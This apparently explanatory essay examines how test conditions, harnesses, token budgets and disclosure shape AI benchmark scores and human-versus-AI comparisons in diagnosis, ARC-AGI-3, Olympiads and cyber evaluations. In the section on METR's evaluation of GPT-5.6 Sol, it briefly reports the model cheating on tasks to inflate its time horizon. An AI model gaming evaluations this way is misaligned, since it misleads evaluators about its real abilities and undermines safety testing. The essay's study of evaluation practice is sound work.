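Other conditions in the 2025 study also affected the doctors' score. Seventeen of the 21 worked in primary care and four as hospital generalists. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. A doctor with a real patient this ill would presumably take longer. The doctors worked through a chat window, where a language model revealed findings only when asked. The AI systems followed the same procedure, but typing questions to a chatbot is much closer to a language model's normal work than to a doctor's.

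Nori and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to judge the diagnoses, and the main version of MAI-DxO also ran on o3. This could have favoured MAI-DxO, but probably not by much. When doctors checked 112 of the judge's verdicts, they disagreed with five, and thought four of those were too strict.

The best of the 21 doctors scored 41 percent, twice the average. That is a better estimate of what a very good generalist can do, but choosing the highest score favors doctors who were lucky. If all 21 had been equally good and had each diagnosed 36 cases, the average number in the study, the luckiest would still have scored about 33 percent.

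The difficulty of the cases also matters. The system's lead was 33 points on the emergency cases. No patient in the 2025 version of the benchmark was healthy or had something harmless, so the test couldn't measure how often the system would alarm a healthy person. A system that always suspects a rare disease has an advantage on cases that a journal chose for being unusual.

### How people can solve every game and score 48 percent

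ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 percent of the games in ARC-AGI-3, while OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public ones. Both can be true because they measure different things. ARC Prize's figure means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed all its levels. OpenAI's figure is the average efficiency score across testers, including those who didn't finish. The benchmark calculates that score by comparing each player's actions with a baseline.

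That baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so those who didn't finish have no effect on it. If the number of finishers is even, ARC Prize takes the slower of the two middle results.

Suppose a game has only one level, ten people try it and five finish. The third-fastest finisher took 30 actions, so the baseline is 30. A player who took 40 scores (30 ÷ 40)², or 56 percent.

| Testers | Actions | Score |
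| --- | --- | --- |
| Three fastest finishers | 20, 25 and 30 | 100% each |
| Fourth finisher | 40 | 56% |
| Fifth finisher | 60 | 25% |
| The other five | Did not finish | 0% each |
| Average of all ten | | 38% |

People can solve this game, yet their average score is 38 percent. Even if all ten had finished, the average would probably have been below 100, because slower players lose points and faster ones can't score above 100 percent for the game. Real games have several levels and give credit for each one completed, which helps explain how players can average 48 percent even when many don't finish.

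An AI result looks different depending on whether it is compared with the average tester's score of 48 or with the 100 earned by a player who matches the baseline on every level. With its memory settings switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 percent on the public games, which is far below 100 but only about ten points below the average tester. The choice hardly matters for GPT-6 Astra, which beat the baseline on nearly every level in the provider's harness. According to ARC Prize, it used about half as many actions on average as the median finisher.

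ARC Prize had 486 people try 414 candidate games and used the same two-in-ten threshold to choose among them. Some games may have qualified by luck. If each person has a 10 percent chance of completing a game, at least two of ten people will complete it about 26 percent of the time. ARC Prize would then correctly describe the game as solvable by people, even though nine in ten people wouldn't solve it in a single session.

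### The Mathematical Olympiads of 2025 and 2026

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad are an unusually strong human baseline. Many have trained for years, and official graders mark their work. In 2025, about 11 percent of the 630 contestants won gold medals, which required at least 35 of 42 points, and five earned full marks.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 that year, with complete solutions to five of the six problems. The table shows what the companies said about the conditions.

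| Condition | Students | OpenAI's model | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Tools | Pen and paper | No tools or internet | Proofs in ordinary language, without translation into Lean |
| Hints | None during the exam | None mentioned | General tips on Olympiad problems, and access to a collection of good solutions |
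| Attempts | One set of answers | Number not stated | Explored several solutions in parallel |
| Grading | Official coordinators | Three former medallists, who had to agree | Official coordinators |

The coordinators could confirm that the solutions Google submitted were correct, and mathematicians could check the proofs OpenAI published. But the coordinators could not confirm how either company's system had produced its answers.

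Giving a system the same 4.5 hours as a student doesn't equalize the amount of thinking. A student can follow one line of thought at a time, while a system can pursue many and submit the best. This is close to Tao's example of a team leader who picks one solution from six students. The tips also didn't mean quite the same thing for Gemini as they would for a student. Students too learn general strategies and study old solutions before the contest, but they can't bring the solutions into the room.

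The companies' models weren't yet on sale. MathArena, an academic project, gave the same problems to models that the public could use. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 13 points, well below the 19 needed for bronze, even though the testers had it write 32 solutions to each problem and select one. So in July 2025, "AI has reached gold-medal level" was a fair description of two companies' unreleased systems, but not of any model the public could use.

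A year later, AFP reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores on the 2026 Olympiad. NDTV reported that seven of the 666 contestants also had perfect scores of 42. If the systems worked under comparable conditions, they tied with the top 1 percent of a select group. Judging that requires the same details as in 2025, especially the number of attempts and who graded the answers. A perfect score also can't show how much more a system could have solved, since the contest has only six problems.

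### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), by the psychologist Chaz Firestone, examines what such comparisons can prove. It uses a distinction from the study of language, infants and animals between competence, which is what someone knows or can do, and performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. For example, a fluent speaker who garbles a long sentence late at night still knows the grammar.

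Firestone, who studies vision, argued that researchers often treat a difference in performance as a difference in competence. For example, an image-recognition network confidently identifies some patterns that look meaningless to people as animals or objects. But the network has to choose from a fixed list of labels that doesn't include "meaningless pattern". When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone gave people a similarly restricted choice, between the network's label and a random one, people picked the network's label about three-quarters of the time. This means some of the apparent difference in vision came from the network's restricted choice of answers.

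He therefore recommended matching the limits on both sides. Researchers can give people a machine's limits, as in that experiment, or give a machine human ones. For example, the human eye sees fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so a network may respond to faint noise that a person can't detect. Researchers can blur the network's input in a similar way before they conclude that it understands pictures differently. If the limits can't be matched, researchers can give each side a task that suits it and tests the same ability, as people who compare species often do.

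In ARC-AGI-3, people and models play the same game under very different limits. People see a coloured picture, while OpenAI notes that models receive each frame as text, with thousands of symbols for a single grid. In the standard harness, models also lose their hidden reasoning after every move. To limit people in the same way, testers would have to show them a page of numbers and erase their memory between moves, apart from their notes, and nobody would expect people to score 48 percent under those conditions.

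Models can have the easier conditions as well. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model run its own code. Astra wrote maze solvers and other small programs for particular games. The human testers couldn't run code and had no scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

People's failures should be interpreted as carefully as machines' failures. The typical unsuccessful attempt in ARC Prize's tests lasted 5.9 minutes, although testers could play for 20 minutes before anyone asked them to stop, so many evidently gave up early. Abandoning a hard game could make sense, because testers earned a bonus for each game they completed and had others to try. Their scores are a fair record of how they performed, but some of them could probably have solved more games if they had kept going.

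Success can also be misleading, because a model that remembers a published medical case can name the disease without any skill at diagnosis. Nori and colleagues therefore held back the 56 most recent cases until their system, MAI-DxO, was finished. Most of these cases appeared after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 cases as on the older ones, which is good evidence that it wasn't just remembering the answers.

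### Are people and machines too different to match?

No set of limits puts people and machines in the same position. Students get tired during an exam, but models don't. A doctor has examined thousands of patients, while a model has read about millions. Testers can match the time, tools or money each side gets, but probably not all three at once, and their choice may determine which side does better.

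There is no single fair condition, but testers don't need one if they report scores under several conditions and describe each. Microsoft's scores of 22 and 36 percent for doctors are both informative, and the difference between them is an estimate of how much references help. ARC Prize similarly tests models in two harnesses.

A fuller comparison for diagnosis would test doctors with and without references and the system with and without search. If the system leads in all four pairings, it is ahead regardless of who can look things up. If the order changes between pairings, the result depends on who has that access, and knowing this is more useful than knowing only which side won under one set of conditions.

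Collecting several human baselines is expensive. A model can retry a case in a new session with no memory of it, but a doctor who has seen the answer can't, so each condition needs new doctors or new cases. ARC Prize recorded 428 hours of play to get a human baseline under one set of conditions. Varying the conditions for the system is therefore usually cheaper than varying them for people. For instance, testers could run the system both in its normal configuration and with a single attempt and no tools.

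Testing under several conditions still doesn't establish what the people or the AI understand. Answering Firestone's question about competence requires experiments designed to rule out other explanations, for example by using new cases that nobody could have memorised. Performance figures may be enough for someone who only wants to know who gets more diagnoses right, as long as the test conditions resemble those of the actual work.

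### One person, a team or an institution?

Nori and colleagues asked whether an AI system should be compared with an individual physician or with a hospital-like team of generalists and specialists. The question is hard to answer for their own system, MAI-DxO, because it is organized like a team. One language model plays five roles, including a doctor who keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, one who argues against the leading theory and one who objects to expensive tests. The most accurate version in 2025 ran several such panels and combined their conclusions.

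The number of agents in the simulated panel is a poor guide to how many doctors it should be compared with, because the five roles are the same model with different instructions, and Microsoft could have added five more without hiring anyone. Nori and colleagues put the cost of running the model at about 15 cents a case. If a doctor's time costs $120 an hour, 11.8 minutes costs about $24. The simulated panel therefore costs much less than one doctor, though the breadth of its medical knowledge is closer to a hospital's.

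A better approach is to ask who would otherwise do the work. In a remote clinic, that may well be one generalist with a few reference books, and Microsoft's comparison fits this case fairly well. In a large hospital, a generalist who suspected a rare cancer would send the patient to an oncologist. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the Science study under an ambitious title, but the study included no specialist teams, so a lead over individual generalists doesn't show that the system is better than medicine as hospitals practise it.

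We can roughly estimate part of the missing comparison. If three generalists with references each had an independent 36 percent chance of solving every case, at least one of them would be right 74 percent of the time. A real group of three would do worse, because they would all miss some of the same cases and wouldn't always recognise the right suggestion. So a group of three generalists probably wouldn't match the system's 83 percent. The right specialist might, but nobody has tested that on these cases.

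The benchmark can't show whether the system beats a whole institution. Its correct answers are the diagnoses that doctors eventually reached in the published cases, with all the time and tests they needed, so a hospital graded against its own diagnoses would score close to 100 percent. A fair test would need cases where the diagnosis was confirmed another way, such as by autopsy or the later course of the illness, so that the hospital's mistakes counted too.

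EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. The study would replace simulated patients with real ones. It would also compare MAI-DxO with the hospital if the researchers recorded the final diagnosis after referrals and follow-up, not just the first doctor's opinion.

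## Which measurement suits which decision, and what must be reported?

The choice of doctors to compare a diagnosis system with depends on who would otherwise do the work. Similarly, the right test conditions for comparing AI systems depend on the decision being made. Four kinds of decision come up most often.

| Decision | What to test | Conditions | A score that would mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
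| Ranking models | Each model in a common harness | The same tasks, tools and budget for all | Each company's best score in its own harness |
| Choosing a product | The system as the buyer will use it | The buyer's kind of work, settings and price | A score from a minimal harness that the buyer won't use |
| Judging danger | The strongest system an attacker could plausibly build | Several harnesses, and a budget that rises until the score levels off | A low score from one short run |
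| Tracking progress | Successive models | The same tasks, harness and budget each time | An old model in an old harness against a new model in a new one |

The camp that wants every model tested through one minimal interface has the better case for ranking models, but for choosing a product, the better case is for testing each model as sold. The third camp is right that buyers and attackers use whole systems, but a developer who already has a harness still needs to compare models to choose one for it.

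Zhang and colleagues give an example of how mixing harnesses can distort a ranking. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a common harness. Running one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, in Claude Code instead raised its score by 9.5 points. If one company's model had been tested in that company's own harness and the others in the common one, any of the six could therefore have ranked first.

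Constant test conditions can also mislead, because a fixed token budget can hold newer models back more than older ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks progress in hacking ability with a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In February, it estimated that leading models' 80 percent time horizon on cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that for models from the past year, the trend is about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens. That would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. It therefore makes sense to keep the old budget for continuity and add a larger one.

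### Why a low score may not be reassuring

Under-elicitation means that a test gets less out of a model than a determined user could. In a product comparison, a company may lose some sales as a result. In a test of whether a model could help someone attack a computer network, under-elicitation could lead the company to release a dangerous model.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an extreme case in which GPT-5.4 scored 0.3 percent on SecEval, a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge. The benchmark limited each answer to five tokens, but the service running the model rejected any limit below 16. All 2,189 requests failed, and the scoring program searched the error messages for the letters A to D. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4 percent. A score of 0.3 percent is obviously suspicious, but a fault that only halved the score could easily go unnoticed.

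A budget that is too small is harder to spot, because the test appears to work. In AISI's collection of short hacking exercises, models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' 80 percent time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI explains that tasks that take people longer also require more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. In separate tests on simulated networks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needed no particular technical skill for this improvement.

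Larger token budgets help much more on some benchmarks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues found that going beyond the budgets typically used in published tests raised scores by about 12 points on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 1.3 on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro. AISI's own summary of this research gives a gain of about 25 percent for the two programming benchmarks, but it measures from 1 million tokens, while published tests already allow up to about 7 million on one and 16 million on the other. On the hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit, so those scores are lower bounds.

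The harness can also affect scores. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three harnesses. On the harder of two sets of questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in its best harness than in its worst, excluding runs affected by a software fault, and 14 points higher including them. The simplest harness also had somewhat different tools, which may explain part of the gap. Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, gained the most from a better harness on these questions, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their harness.

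*We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* includes a guess that the gap between what models can do and what users get out of them has shrunk or stayed level since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now brings out much of a model's ability during training. That is plausible for tasks like those in training. But the argument assumes that the user uses about as many tokens as the training runs did, so it is compatible with AISI's finding that larger token budgets produce large gains.

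A worked example shows how little a failed test may prove. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a model could carry out some dangerous task in a good harness, and that a model without the ability always fails the test. If a weak test misses the ability 80 percent of the time, then after a failure

chance that the model has the ability = (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44 percent

Failing the weak test barely changes the odds. If a strong test misses the ability only 10 percent of the time, the same calculation gives a 9 percent chance that the ability is present despite a failure. A success on either test shows that at least one system can do the task.

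### How evaluators look for the upper end

METR treats its published time horizons as reasonable lower bounds. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning harnesses for two of the models in its main study, and less on the others.

OpenAI also helped METR (2026) with its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It provided the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safety restrictions, so that refusals would be less likely to hide an ability. It gave METR a guide to setting up the Codex harness and access to the model's raw reasoning, which can help an evaluator tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or misread the instructions. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before publication.

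Even with this access, METR couldn't settle on one figure. The technology news site eWeek (2026) reports a time horizon of 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR trusts its test, and cheating doesn't show that Sol could do the task properly. But 11.3 hours could be too low, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks properly if it had been unable to cheat.

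AISI now tests leading models at several budgets. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether larger budgets still let a model solve harder tasks. If they don't, a low score is much better evidence that the model lacks the ability, at least in that harness.

An evaluator also has to decide how much money and labor to put into elicitation, since almost any system looks more dangerous with a billion dollars and a hundred engineers behind it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that the resources for elicitation should match those of the attackers it is worried about. That rule is sensible, but the review also calls for the developer to state what resources it assumes. AISI mentions cost per success as a way to judge whether attackers could afford an attack. A cost of $50,000 per success matters if the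 worry is a hostile government, but much less if it is a teenager acting alone. An attack that is too expensive now may become affordable as prices fall, though, and a company can't take back a model whose weights it has published.

### A minimum report

Readers need at least eleven facts to judge which of these decisions a score can support. The table applies them to an invented headline, "Heron solves 90 percent of coding test", and adds other invented details.

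| Item | Entry for Heron's 90 percent |
| --- | --- |
| Model version | Heron 2.1, as sold on 4 March |
| Harness version | The maker's coding product, version 5.3 |
| Tools and blocked sites | File search, editor, command line and web search; pages hosting the benchmark or its fixes blocked |
| Reasoning effort | High |
| Attempts and selection rule | Eight per task; a second model picks one |
| Checker | The benchmark's software tests, run only on the chosen answer |
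| Hardware limits | 4 processor cores, 8 gigabytes of memory and 2 hours per attempt |
| Human role | Engineers restarted 31 stuck attempts but gave no hints |
| Cost | $20 a task, including selection but not engineers' time |
| Number of runs | The whole procedure, once |
| Tasks tried | All 100, with none left out |

A fairer headline would be "Heron solves 74 percent of coding tasks in one try, 90 percent with eight tries and engineers on hand". It includes the two facts that most affect how a reader understands the score. The first paragraph of the article could add that the higher score cost $20 a task instead of $2, and the rest can go in a table.

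The report also helps people who want to use the score for another purpose. A safety evaluator would notice the two-hour limit and ask what Heron could do in twenty hours. Someone ranking models would see that a fair comparison requires giving a rival model the same eight attempts and using the same rule to choose among them.

### What testers and companies disclose

ARC Prize already publishes much of this. Its policy is to report results from its two harnesses separately and label each score with the harness that produced it. It releases its testing code, the settings for each model and replays of the games. Models get no extra tools unless the published settings list them, and ARC Prize promises to explain why if it leaves out a level of reasoning effort. The main gap is that each score comes from a single run.

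Terminal-Bench 4.0 focuses on the machine and the tasks. Its developers ran the tasks with far more computing resources than the tasks needed, then chose limits that didn't affect the scores, a method they took from Anthropic's experiment with memory limits. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely reach. Testers must rerun the systems when the first digit of the version number changes, and regrade the saved answers when the second changes. When the third changes, the old results still stand.

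A benchmark's version number matters more for tracking progress than for ranking systems. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them in version 2.1 raised scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the order of 19 systems, so either version would do for ranking those systems. But anyone who compared an old system's score on version 2.0 with a new system's score on version 2.1 could mistake a gain of up to 12 points from the fixes for progress.

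Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" for describing the harness, with seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, logging, verification and permissions. *Reasoning Is More Than the Model* describes AlphaDiana, software that runs different models and harnesses with standard budgets, scoring and logs. Software like this could fill in much of a report automatically.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published information left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the limit on output length. For tests of agents, the plan and limits of the evaluation were missing every time. The paper also compared 180 cases in which both the developer and an outside party had reported a score.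 On average, the outside parties gave 16.6 percent of the basic settings and the developers gave 0.0 percent.

The true figures are probably somewhat better. The data came from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers, so the audit could miss a setting that a company disclosed only in a footnote or a long PDF. But a reader comparing two scores could easily miss it too. Independent checks are rare. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5 percent threshold about half the time.

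Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complained about the same problem in early September, when Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models in one week. Going by the published scores, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best model for agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6. Marie doubted this because the companies had disclosed so little about their harnesses, prompts and tools.

### The Astra scores that changed after launch

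OpenAI published the launch post for one of those releases, GPT-6 Astra, shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, withdrew it and then published it again. OpenAI wouldn't say why, except that the reason had nothing to do with the scores. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that several scores had changed.

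| Score | 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 3 September, about 5:20 p.m. | 4 September, evening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (hacking) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

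Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6 percent. Its lead over Fable 5.1 therefore grew from about 10 points to 20 and then fell to 15, although neither model had changed.

Anka Reuel, who led the disclosure audit, and Mike Hardy, both at Stanford, suggested this could be "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get better numbers. They said a company can do this very quickly and that it helps with marketing. They also criticised Astra's system card, the technical document released with the model, for omitting even the number of questions in the hallucination test.

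Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, thought launch logistics were the more likely cause. The model version, settings, harness and grading often keep changing until the last few days, so he wasn't surprised that the scores changed too. OpenAI said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that it had corrected the figures to give its best estimates.

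The pattern fits Chen's explanation somewhat better. Within about a day, OpenAI reversed the change that most favored Astra. Some revisions made competitors look better, including higher scores for two Anthropic models on a medical benchmark. Sol's higher ExploitBench score also made Astra's improvement over Sol look smaller. OpenAI later said that this score came from a reasoning level customers can't buy, and that it was considering a return to 5.5 percent. But noise of a few points doesn't explain Fable 5.1's drop of almost ten points.

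Another change does look like maximising. OpenAI reported Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 percent in a draft sent to journalists and about 99.9 percent in the published post. These match ARC Prize's scores in the same harness at maximum and high reasoning effort respectively, so OpenAI apparently switched to the best of six single runs. OpenAI did state in a note on the page that scores were the maximum at any effort.

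Archived copies of a web page can't show why someone changed a number. Chen suggested that companies state what changed about a test whenever they revise a score. One line beside each new figure, such as "different reasoning level" or "grading error corrected", would have answered most of the questions about Astra.

### Cost, secrecy and unread reports

Testing every combination of model, harness and setting is expensive. ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra, one for each combination of two harnesses and six effort levels, cost about $358,500. But recording the conditions of a completed test costs almost nothing. To measure the effect of the harness, Zhang and colleagues suggest a minimum of four combinations, with two models each tested in two harnesses.

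Evaluators can also test several budgets without paying for separate runs at each one. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded, so their 10-million-token runs also gave them a score for every smaller budget. The estimates for small budgets may be a little off, since a system told it had few tokens might work differently. Very large budgets are still expensive for safety testing, and AISI is trying to forecast their results from cheaper runs.

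A stronger objection is that companies may want to keep their harnesses secret. A good harness can take months to build, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companies have good commercial reasons to make theirs different. But the minimum report doesn't require the code. A company can name the version of its harness and disclose the number of attempts, the cost and the human role without revealing much. It can also show the details to an outside evaluator in confidence, as OpenAI did with METR, though the evaluation is less independent if the company has to approve what the evaluator publishes. If even the version and the tools have to stay secret, the score can still help a customer who buys the same product, but it is poor evidence that the model inside is better than a rival model.

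Few people read long reports. Reuel and colleagues point out that earlier checklists for documenting AI didn't catch on widely, partly because filling them in repeated work that developers had already done. The policy specialists they interviewed had little time for technical details. Their system therefore collects existing records automatically and shows a plain-language summary by default, with the full settings available to researchers. If a prompt is missing, for example, readers see a note that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model.

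A report can be useful even if most people never open it. Forlini found the Astra changes by comparing old copies of a page that most visitors had probably skimmed once. Few of Heron's customers would read all eleven lines of its report, but the journalist writing the headline would need only those on attempts, people and cost.
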